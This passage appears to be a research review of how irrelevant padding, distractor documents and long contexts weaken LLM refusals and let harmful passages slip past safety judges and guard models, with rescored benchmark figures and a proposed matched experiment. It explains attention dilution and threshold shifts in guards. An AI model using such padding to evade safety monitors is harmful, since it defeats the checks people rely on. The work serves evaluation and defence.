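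*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied the length and formatting of responses judged by reward models, which score responses during the training of chat models. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the best model chose correctly on only 28.4% of mathematics pairs and 30.7% of code pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on safety pairs averaged 95.7% over all the style combinations, which implies at least 87% when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. But a safety pair usually contrasted a refusal with an answer, while two mathematics solutions might differ in a single step. A model that only looked for refusals would do well on many of the safety pairs, and an added apology exploits this shortcut.

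The third study, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), changed the layout, wording and length of responses, and concluded that judges were more robust on two safety benchmarks than on student essays. But this result depends on how robustness is measured. The safety judges mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts, while the essay judges had to match a score from one to six. The essay judges scored only 37.5% on exact copies and between 35.0% and 52.5% on the three altered layouts, so layout did no clear damage. On HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, judges scored 68.2% on exact copies and 50.0% to 61.7% on altered layouts. Measured by the drop from exact copies, safety verdicts look more fragile than essay scores. With about ten items per test, the data are too limited to be confident in either conclusion.

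In these studies, safety judges' verdicts tend to change with features that usually accompany a safe response, but not with features that mislead judges of quality, such as length. The studies don't show that safety judges are more easily distracted in general.

### How an artifact enters a published safety score

Many safety benchmarks report the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, usually as determined by a judge. Suppose two models each comply with 40% of harmful requests, and the judge detects 95% of the harmful responses without raising false alarms. Both models should score 38%. If one of them apologises before complying, and the apology flips a fifth of the judge's correct verdicts, that model scores 30.4% and appears almost eight points safer, even though both models comply equally often.

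Real models differ in such habits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, which can create systematic errors in safety scores. It is unclear how often this has changed a published ranking. Zhou and colleagues found that judges disagreed about which of four models was safest, but the rankings were already unstable when the replies were resampled, so they couldn't attribute the disagreement to the added text. They recommend scoring the same replies again with harmless additions and reporting how much the result changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a "Judge Card" that would list such figures beside a judge's accuracy.

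Multiple-choice tests of task accuracy mostly avoid this problem because they have an answer key. If irrelevant documents in a prompt lead a chat model to write longer answers, cite sources or apologise more, the same choices still get the same marks. A safety judge may give a different verdict because of such changes, so an experiment that uses one to measure the effect of distractors can record a change in safety when only the style of the responses has changed.

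## Does a chat model's refusal of harmful requests fall along with its task accuracy?

Irrelevant text usually lowers a chat model's task accuracy, but it can raise the refusal rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Few experiments have measured both on the same models with the same added text, and in those, accuracy and refusal rate often move in different directions. Some changes in the refusal rate have little to do with safety, because a model that can no longer follow its task may refuse it, or may try to carry out a harmful request and fail.

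### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, made the most direct comparison. They tested agents, models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful tasks in eight categories, harmless versions of them, and simulated tools that can't do real damage. The researchers used the easiest form of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that the agents could do the tasks when no padding was added.

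A rubric scored how much of each task the agent completed, so a high score on a harmful task is bad. A language model separately classified whether the agent had refused. An agent that refused halfway through kept credit for the steps it had already taken.

The padding was between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens long, and went either before or after the task description. There were four kinds:

- random tokens
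- fiction
- encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Some of the other tasks in the fourth kind were harmful, so it is not strictly a distractor. The table compares no padding with the longest padding of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Refusal rate |
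|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% | Fell to about a third | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell sharply | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Rose, then returned to its starting level | Dipped slightly, then jumped |
| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Fell slightly from a low level | Stayed very high |

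GPT-4.1-nano refused more as it became less capable. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered refusals like these, but at least some of the new refusals were probably a response to the harm in the task. Confusion, an obvious alternative explanation, should affect harmful and harmless tasks about equally, so both scores should fall by the same factor. The harmless score halved, while the harmful score fell to a third of its original value, which is an extra loss of about a third. The new refusals would cause a loss of about that size, since the share of harmful tasks that the agent did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. This is a rough check, because the published figures are rounded and the harmful tasks may have been harder.

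The paper gives Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in the abstract but about 40%, half its original value, in the results section. At that length the agent could not complete the harmless tasks either, so even the 10% figure is less alarming than it looks. The range to worry about is between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, where Grok had started to refuse less but could still do harmless tasks. Its scores on harmful tasks in that range stayed close to its score without padding, so the drop in refusals apparently led to little extra harm.

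Padding before the task lowered scores less than padding after it for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4.1-nano also scored highest with fiction as padding and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. But these comparisons cover only harmful tasks, where a lower score can mean either more refusals or less ability, so they don't show which kind of padding weakens refusal.

A small share of refusals came after the agent had used a tool. Longer padding increased that share, especially for Grok. A late refusal counts the same as an immediate one in the refusal rate, even though the agent may already have done part of the harmful task.

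Two other studies measured refusal, or something like it, alongside an ability. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that meaningless filler tokens, which a software fault can expose to a model, lowered text quality in several models and weakened refusals in the one model tested for safety. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used formatting rules instead of harmful requests. Over the course of a conversation with about 10,000 tokens of added tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a rule against bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but it always obeyed a rule to include an incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no such decline. Refusing also requires a model to hold back from doing something, so it might weaken in the same way. However, chat models are trained to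 refuse harmful requests, whereas Gamage chose rules that safety training doesn't cover.

### Refusals with random documents and old chats

Lee and colleagues found that their distractors lowered question-answering scores in every model they tested. They also measured refusals in four of those models, adding random documents or unrelated chat histories to harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. All the requests had already been rewritten to make models more likely to comply.

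The refusal rates below are ordinary averages over the two benchmarks. The question-answering changes are averages over the six datasets described earlier.

| Model | Added text | Change in question answering (points) | Refusal rate without (%) | Refusal rate with (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random documents | −4.8 | 38.2 | 49.0 | +10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unrelated chats | −5.5 | 38.2 | 43.2 | +5.0 |
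| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random documents | −6.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unrelated chats | −6.4 | 42.5 | 57.5 | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Random documents | −10.9 | 38.7 | 37.7 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Unrelated chats | −6.2 | 38.7 | 43.0 | +4.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Random documents | −6.6 | 82.5 | 76.0 | −6.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Unrelated chats | −8.7 | 82.5 | 80.0 | −2.5 |

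Question answering got worse in all eight rows, while the refusal rate rose in four and fell in four. Judging by the percentages, each benchmark probably contributed only about 100 requests, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The 15-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably too large to be chance. Lee and colleagues call the drop for gpt-oss-120b minor, but with random documents its refusal rate fell by as many points as its question-answering score.

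A higher refusal rate could mean that a model refuses everything more often. To check this, the researchers added the same kinds of distractors to harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that look unsafe. Refusals of these questions stayed about the same or fell.

They conclude that the models became better at detecting the rewritten requests, and suggest that distractors amplify subtle signs of tampering. The table only partly supports this idea. If unrelated text made those signs clearer, both kinds should increase refusals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often only with chats, and gpt-oss-120b refused less often with both.

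A simpler explanation is that the rewriting works through its wording, and thousands of tokens of unrelated text may weaken the effect of that wording, much as they weaken a model's ability to answer a question. The model would then refuse more because the trick fails, without having detected anything. XSTest refusals would also stay the same, since those questions contain no trick.

A third possibility is that the model is confused and replies that the documents don't cover the request, as Phi-4 did when given documents about gardening. XSTest doesn't fully rule this out, because its short, harmless questions are easier to answer from memory than a long, convoluted request.

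Repeating the test with plainly worded harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations. The first two depend on the rewriting, so neither predicts more refusals of plain requests. If the models also refused more plain requests, confusion or general caution would be more likely. Asking the models directly whether each rewritten request is harmful would help distinguish the first two, since only better detection predicts more correct answers.

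Models' refusal of plainly stated harmful requests seems to hold up fairly well in long inputs. In a control condition of *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), 15 models stopped short of full compliance 95% of the time on average when the request was placed within 64,000 tokens of text. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 55% of the time.

The main text of *Lost in the Noise* gives a different impression. In it, Lee and colleagues write that random distractors can "bypass guardrails", but they base this on multiple-choice tests of social bias, self-awareness and survival instinct, not on refusals. One of their examples is Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on the bias test, but that happened with hard negatives. With random documents, it scored 90.0%. Unrelated chats did lower its survival-instinct score from 84.4% to 53.7%. But a model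 may also choose the wrong option because it misread the question, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its values or guardrails have changed.

### Documents related to the request

Safety falls more when the added text is about the harmful subject. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 web texts on risky subjects, averaging 5,424 words, and paired each with an instruction meant to draw out an unsafe response. Across 16 models, the average share of safe results fell from 69.6% with the instruction alone to 35.2% with the text added. The drop ranged from 12 percentage points (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 61 (Llama 3.1 8B).

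These figures are weak evidence about distractors, because the text is relevant and may supply the material that makes a response harmful. The scoring also exaggerates the drop. Each model read the long version twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and the result counted as safe only if both responses were safe. A model that responds safely 70% of the time would score 49% if the text had no effect and its failures in the two positions were independent. Real failures tend to coincide, so the distortion is smaller than 21 points, but it could still be a substantial part of the average 34-point loss.

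Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to measuring the effect of distractors. They gave four models 400 of the instructions, presented alone, with random words, with a text about a different risky subject, or with the original text. All four models were least safe with the original text, while the random words and the text on a different subject had similar effects. The kind of added text made relatively little difference for the two Llama 3.1 models.

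Another test varied the length of the text, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Because the later paragraphs were less relevant, the Llama results suggest that length itself weakens safety in some models. The study did not measure task accuracy, so it can't show whether the models' abilities also declined.

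Documents from a search system can have a similar effect even when they contain nothing harmful. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% with safe documents. These documents were search results for the request, so they may have been related enough to help answer it or to prompt the model to recall harmful information.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated related documents from random ones. They asked five open-weight models harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They then checked whether each answer was correct and whether safety judges called it unsafe.

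| Model | Correct harmful answers, no documents (%) | Related documents without the answer (%) | Random documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Random documents produced the fewest unsafe responses overall. With related documents, Qwen became less safe than with no documents, Phi-4 became slightly less safe, and the other three models stayed about as safe or improved. The researchers take the results with random documents as evidence that a longer input alone doesn't make a model unsafe.

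But the models also almost stopped giving correct answers to the harmful questions. They may have refused more firmly, or they may have looked for the answer in documents about birds and trees and failed to find it. Testing harmless questions with random documents would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should fall there too if the second is right. The study's harmless questions came with no documents, with the answer, or with a mixture of distractors and limited evidence. Accuracy in the mixed setting was only 20 to 33%, but it is unknown how much of that was due to the limited evidence.

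### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate can leave out a lot about how a model responds. For example, suppose a chat model receives 100 requests to write threatening letters to the night shift at the Harrow Lane plant, first on their own and then with pages of irrelevant text about lighthouses.

| Outcome | Alone | With the added pages |
|---|---|---|
| Declines because the letter would be harmful | 60 | 40 |
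| Declines because it is confused | 0 | 15 |
| Tries to write the letter but fails | 10 | 25 |
| Writes the letter | 30 | 20 |

The model declines because of harm a third less often. Both common measures make this easy to miss, because the refusal rate falls only from 60% to 55% and the model writes fewer threatening letters. If a later version handles long inputs better but has the same weakened refusals, it will write more of the letters.

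A model can refuse fewer harmful requests without giving more successful harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to only 2.7%, so about half of its responses were neither. When the same model ran inside DrugAgent, a scientific agent, it refused only 8.7% of harmful requests, but its rate of successful harmful answers also fell, to 1.3%. The refusal counts rely on keywords, so they probably miss some refusals with unusual wording.

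Scoring only completed harm has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by failing at the task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran AgentHarm on 19 models and defined safety as one minus the share of the harmful tasks' criteria that a model met, ignoring whether it refused. Among the 18 models that also had scores on two other safety benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, but the second-lowest score on the science questions of GPQA. Weak models don't always score well on safety, though, since Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and a safety score of only 0.35.

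Refusals can also come from outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a provider's filter on inputs, the model's own refusal and a filter on finished outputs, which a benchmark may combine into one rate. On one set of 97 harmful prompts, the provider's filter stopped 18.6% of those sent to Claude Opus 5. Such filters do the same job as guard models, which miss more harm in longer texts, so padding could lower a measured refusal rate by weakening the filter even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Hadeliya and colleagues used all their models through commercial services and acknowledge that they couldn't separate the filters' effects from the models' own refusals.

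Sorting refusals by their stated reason would identify some that result from confusion. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited an inability to help. If distractors confuse a model into refusing, the share citing an inability to help should rise well above 1%. This method would miss some cases, because a confused model can also give a stock refusal with no reason.

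Some newer benchmarks separate these outcomes. *SABER* (2026) classifies each run of a coding agent as safe completion, safe refusal, incapable or harmful. It classified 12.5% of runs as incapable. An agent that refuses outright gets no credit for safety if there was a clear safe way to do the task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separately measures success on harmless tasks, safety on harmful ones, and unnecessary refusals. It also keeps an agent's tools and surroundings the same and changes only the facts that determine whether an action is permitted.

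A test of distractors could combine these methods by giving each model matched harmful and harmless tasks, adding the same text to both, and recording why the model declined. Dividing the score on harmful tasks by the score on harmless ones would give a rough measure of willingness that doesn't fall just because the model has become less capable. For GPT-4.1-nano in the padding experiment, that ratio fell by about a third. For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, the ratio is undefined because the harmless score was zero.

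## Which loses more when both are measured on one scale?

In the published figures, harm detection falls far more than task accuracy. Llama Guard 3 detects 52 fewer of every 100 harmful passages in texts of 32,768 words than in texts of 256 words. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, and it answers about four fewer of every 100 questions correctly with padding. The gap is smaller when both results are put on a common scale, but it remains. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this remaining gap may have little to do with safety.

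### Chance level and balanced accuracy

A drop in a score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would earn. Guessing earns 50% on a test with two equally common answers and 10% on an exam with ten options. A fall from 60% to 50% therefore wipes out everything that a model could do on the two-way test, but only a fifth of what it could do on the exam. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the score without padding, *A*<sub>1</sub> the score with it and *g* the score from guessing, the share of the margin over chance that a model loses is

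(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>) / (*A*<sub>0</sub> − *g*).

A guard that flags texts at random has an unsafe recall equal to the share it flags, so unsafe recall has no fixed chance level. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of unsafe recall and safe recall, has a fixed chance level of 50%, which is also the score of a guard that gives every text the same label.

In LongGuard's results, Llama Guard 3's unsafe recall falls from 66.1% to 14.5% and its safe recall rises from 92.1% to 98.3%. Its balanced accuracy therefore falls from 79.1% to 56.4%, a loss of 78% of its margin over chance. The average loss across all fifteen rows of the results is similar, at 82%, although unreadable outputs account for some of it.

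### Discriminability and threshold

A drop in balanced accuracy can still come from either of two changes. Suppose a guard gives every text a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Padding could make the scores of safe and unsafe texts more alike, so that no threshold would separate them well. It could also lower all the scores together, so that the guard would flag fewer texts, but lowering the threshold would restore its accuracy.

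Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these changes. In its simplest form, the scores of safe texts and of unsafe texts follow two bell curves of equal width. *Discriminability*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *threshold*, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that the guard is reluctant to flag. If *H* is unsafe recall and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

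*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

| Llama Guard 3 | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall, *H* (%) | 66.14 | 14.50 |
| False alarm rate, *F* (%) | 7.88 | 1.75 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.42 | −1.06 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.41 | −2.11 |
| Discriminability, *d′* | 1.83 | 1.05 |
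| Threshold, *c* | 0.50 | 1.58 |

Discriminability fell by 43%, and the threshold also moved a long way towards "safe". Under the model, resetting the threshold at 32,768 words to restore the original false alarm rate of 7.9% would let the guard catch about 36% of the unsafe texts instead of 14.5%, recovering 21 of the 52 percentage points lost. With the best possible threshold at each length, balanced accuracy would fall from 82% to 70%, a loss of 37% of the margin over chance rather than 78%.

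Instructions can also move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas to refusals in 13 chat models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. The average *c* was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in every model. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered *c*, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The study measured refusals rather than guard verdicts, and the three newest models answered only about 30 requests per condition. Still, if a few sentences of instructions can move a chat model's threshold, thousands of words of padding probably sometimes do too.

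The rescored figures also change which guards look robust.

| Guard | Change in unsafe recall (points) | Margin over chance lost (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | −51.6 | 78 | 1.83 to 1.05 | 0.50 to 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | −54.4 | 60 | 2.19 to 1.24 | −0.07 to 1.05 |
| PolyGuard | −41.5 | 52 | 1.84 to 0.77 | −0.48 to 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | −14.8 | 25 | 1.87 to 1.33 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

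PolyGuard lost fewer points of recall than Llama Guard 3 but a larger share of its discriminability (58% against 43%). It flags texts so readily that, at the longest length, it still flagged half of the unsafe texts, along with 22% of the safe ones. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's threshold hardly moved, so nearly all of its small loss came from reduced discriminability, though the 6.5% of its outputs that were unreadable make that loss look larger than it was.

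### How far to trust the split

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and a single pair of rates can't show whether they are. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The curves differed in width in all 42 conditions, and the narrower one was usually 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other.

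Unsafe texts in a long haystack could easily have the wider curve, because guards catch harmful prompts much more often at the ends of a text than in the middle. If the ratio were 0.8 at both lengths, Llama Guard 3's loss of discriminability would be 59% rather than 43%, and if it were 0.6, the loss would be 84%. The effect of resetting the threshold depends less on this assumption. Unsafe recall at the original false alarm rate would be 31% or 26% respectively, instead of 36%. So the move towards "safe" probably explains between a fifth and two fifths of the lost recall, and the rest is a real loss of discriminability.

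A better estimate would need the guard's score for every text. Chen and colleagues recorded this score for six guards as the difference between the model's internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe", but they analysed only the unsafe texts. The same scores for the safe texts would give the false alarm rate at every threshold, so there would be no need to assume that the scores follow bell curves.

Judging long texts in pieces recovers some of the lost discriminability. Chen and colleagues also tested this method, flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. They chose the piece size separately for each guard and text length. Averaged over six guards, unsafe recall rose from roughly 55% to 85%, while the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. A lower threshold alone can't explain these changes, because *d′* also rose by about half a unit. Very small pieces are a poor choice because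 each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The guards wrongly flagged 35% of the longest safe texts when these were split into 64 pieces, and 75% when they were split into 512.

### The same scale for an exam

MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so random guessing gets about 10% right. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell 3.6 points from 74.9%, a loss of about 5.5% of its margin over chance. Llama Guard 3 lost 78% of its margin, about fourteen times as large a share.

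Multiple-choice scores can also be converted to *d′* by assuming that the model rates every option and picks the highest. Mistral's *d′* falls from about 2.26 to 2.13, a loss of roughly 6%, against 43% for Llama Guard 3 under the equal-width assumption. Llama Guard 3's loss is therefore about seven times Mistral's, down from fourteen times in the original comparison. Part of the original gap arose because a guard can drift towards one answer, whereas a model choosing among ten shuffled options has no "safe" label to drift towards. These *d′* values are only loosely comparable. When Cacioli measured *d′* in the same models from four-option questions and from confidence, the two results differed by 1.9 on average.

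The result depends on which models are compared. In the gpt-oss family, harm detection and task accuracy lose similar amounts with moderate padding, and task accuracy can lose more with very long padding. The guard model GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost 5% of its margin over chance at 4,096 words, 11% at 16,384 and 25% at 32,768. The larger gpt-oss-120b lost between 5% and 6% of its margin on GPQA, a four-option benchmark, with 10,000 tokens of random letters before the question, and 39% with Rodionov and colleagues' 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. This comparison isn't fair either, because the Shakespeare text is longer and GPQA needs long reasoning, but it shows that a large gap isn't inevitable.

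The comparison between Llama Guard 3 and Mistral Large 3 is unfair in several ways that rescoring cannot fix. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3 is far larger. The guard's padding was several times as long and was real prose, while Mistral's was random letters. Mistral's question always came after the padding and contained everything the model needed, whereas the guard had to find a passage that could be anywhere in the input.

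### A question acts as a pointer

Even if the model, the padding and the position were the same, the two tasks would also differ in how closely the prompt's wording matches the passage the model has to find. A question about when the Harrow Lane plant replaced its mercury cells names the plant, the cells and the event, so a model can look for those words. The instruction to a guard model describes only general categories, such as violent crime, and neither of those words appears in a call to chain the doors and burn the place down.

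If shared wording helps a model find the passage that answers a factual question, padding should reduce accuracy more when the question and passage have less wording in common. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested this on 18 models in *Context Rot*. They wrote two questions, one of them about the best writing advice from a college classmate. For each question, they wrote eight "needles", answers to be hidden in longer text, which varied in how closely their wording resembled the question. The models did well on most needles in short inputs. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that resembled the question less. Each needle stayed the same throughout, so its difficulty alone can't explain the decline. However, the test used only two questions, and the researchers work for Chroma, which sells search technology and benefits if long inputs look unreliable.

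They also found no notable effect of the needle's position, although position mattered a great deal for the guards in LongGuard. Perhaps a model can find a passage anywhere if it has specific words to look for, but differences between the two sets of models could also explain the contrasting results.

In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed most of the words shared by each question and the sentence needed to answer it. For example, one question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the relevant sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and eleven other models fell below half of their short-text scores. Most of the questions also require outside knowledge (here, that the museum is in Helsinki), so some of the decline may come from having to make that connection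 in a long text rather than from the lack of shared words.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for the same small models on NoLiMa and on an ordinary question-answering task. Guessing would score near zero on both tasks, so the last column also approximates the share of the margin over chance.

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens (%) | 32,000 tokens (%) | Share of score lost (%) |
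|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary questions | 86.4 | 77.0 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary questions | 85.2 | 75.4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 | 87 |

Models lose about as much on NoLiMa as most guards do, although its questions don't concern safety. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the gap between guards and exam scores reflects a special weakness in harm detection. However, NoLiMa was much harder for the models from the start, and models may lose a larger share of their score on a task simply because they already do poorly on it.

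A general instruction also makes a model check more of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid one run of five words that met certain spelling rules in about 128,000 tokens of random strings, then asked models to find either one such run or all of them. The right answer was the same in both cases, but a model asked for all of them can't stop at the first. When asked for all runs instead of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 91% to 20% with little reasoning and from 93% to 59% with more. MiniMax 2.7 fell from 50% to 30%. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 fell by only two or three points, which could be chance with 100 examples each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, but only because it had refused some of the requests for one run. Part of the effect may come from the limit on output length, since running out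 of tokens was the main cause of failure across the benchmark.

This argument somewhat overstates a guard's disadvantage. Training has presumably taught the guard what threats look like, so the instruction doesn't have to supply all the cues. Harmful sentences may also stand out more than an ordinary fact would. Only a direct comparison can settle whether these advantages make up for the cues missing from the instruction.

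### A matched experiment

A fair test would use one model, one set of texts and one distractor, and change only the query. The Harrow Lane paragraph would work for every condition if some copies contained the threat and others contained a harmless sentence with a similar structure, such as "Somebody should peel the potatoes during the night shift and put the soup on." The lighthouse text would surround every copy, provided it mentions neither cooking nor violence.

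| Query | What the model looks for | Copies where the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text say that the Harrow Lane plant replaced its mercury cells? | A named fact | Those with the sentence about the cells |
| Does the text contain anything harmful? | Any harm | Those with the threat |
| Does the text contain anything about cooking? | Any mention of a harmless topic | Those with the sentence about soup |

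Each query needs equal numbers of texts where the answer is "yes" and "no", so that all three queries have the same chance level and *d′* can be calculated the same way. The cooking query is the key control because, like the harm query, it names a category rather than a fact, but it has nothing to do with safety. If padding makes the model miss the soup as often as the threat, the cause is the general instruction. Harm detection is more fragile if the model still finds the soup but misses the threat. A fourth query, asking whether the text calls for burning down the Harrow Lane plant, would show whether telling the model specifically what to look for restores harm detection.

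Several details would decide whether the result means anything:

- The three tasks should be equally hard in short texts. Otherwise the hardest one may lose most for reasons unrelated to its subject. The researchers could choose sentences that give a similar *d′* at 256 words, without letting any task start near 100%.
- The researchers should read the probability that the model gives to "yes" and, at each length, set the threshold on separate texts so that the false alarm rate is always, say, 10%. They should also report the results with the original threshold, because a deployed guard usually keeps it.
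- The target sentence should appear at the same positions for every query, and the query should come in the same place.
- Unreadable answers and refusals need their own count, separate from misses.
- Per-item flips, corrected for chance, should accompany the averages. Since every query uses the same padding, the flips would also show whether a particular stretch of lighthouse text hides both the threat and the soup.

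The sample has to be fairly large because the result is a difference between two drops, which combines the errors of four recall figures. With 500 "yes" texts per query at each length, the 95% interval would be about nine points either way in the worst case, though using matched texts should narrow it. A sample of this size is enough to detect a gap like the one between guards and exams, but not a small one.

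No published study seems to include the harmless-topic control. The dilution test by Ghorbanpour and Fraser comes closest. Changing its prompt to define cooking instead of toxicity, and replacing its toxic sentences with sentences about food, would supply most of the missing control. The new prompt should keep the instruction to output nothing if unsure. That instruction encourages a model not to flag, so it would shift the threshold for only one topic if the other prompt left it out.

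## Why does added text hide harmful content, and does the same mechanism lower question answering?

Guard models miss harmful passages in long texts at least partly because the added text takes up attention that would otherwise go to the passage. The same can presumably happen to a sentence that answers a question. But question answering can also fail because a model gives words from the added text as its answer, a problem that barely affects guard models. The evidence for two separate mechanisms is fairly good, although no published study seems to have looked for both in one model.

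### How filler takes attention from a passage

Take the 14-word call to burn down the Harrow Lane plant, and treat each word as one token. Suppose an attention head gives every filler word a score of 0 and every word of the threat a score of *s*. In the formula given earlier for turning scores into weights (the softmax), each filler word then adds 1 to the total, and each word of the threat adds *e<sup>s</sup>*. With *m* words of filler, the threat's share of the head's attention is

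14*e<sup>s</sup>* / (14*e<sup>s</sup>* + *m*).

A 256-word text has 242 words of filler around the threat, and a 32,768-word text has 32,754.

| Score of the threat's words, *s* | Share of attention, 256 words (%) | Share of attention, 32,768 words (%) | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 128 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.9 | 63 |
| 6 | 96 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 99 | 56 | 1.8 |

The scores are the same at both lengths, so the share falls only because the total includes more filler. Each doubling of the filler halves the ratio of attention on the threat to attention on the filler. To keep that ratio constant while the filler grows about 135-fold, *s* would have to rise by the natural logarithm of 135, or about 4.9.

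### Attention, margin and recall in six guards

Chen and colleagues measured this effect in Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. A guard produces its verdict at the last token of the input. For each attention head, they separately added up the attention from that token to the harmful passage, the filler, and everything else (mainly the guard's instructions and the chat template). They then averaged each total over all heads and layers.

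As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. Attention to the filler rose, while attention to the instructions and template fell only slightly in most guards. The drop for the harmful passage is small given that the text became 128 times longer. In the example above, a drop of this size would require a score between 6 and 7. Most of the attention that the harmful passage still receives in a long text therefore probably comes from heads that strongly favour it.

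The researchers also measured each guard's *margin*, its internal score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A positive margin gives an "unsafe" verdict. As harmful texts grew longer, the average margin shrank in all six guards, and recall fell with it. In several guards, many of these texts ended up with margins below zero.

When the added text repeated the harmful passage, attention to the passage rose with length, and most guards' margins stayed about the same or rose slightly. These texts contain no filler that could take attention from the passage, so they are a weaker control than they appear. Average recall across all guards also fell somewhat on these texts, and dilution can't explain that drop.

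Attention, margin and recall all change with length, which could be the only reason they move together. Chen and colleagues tested this by computing partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that varies with the logarithm of length. They used 48 averages, one for each guard at each of eight lengths.

| Pair | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
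| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
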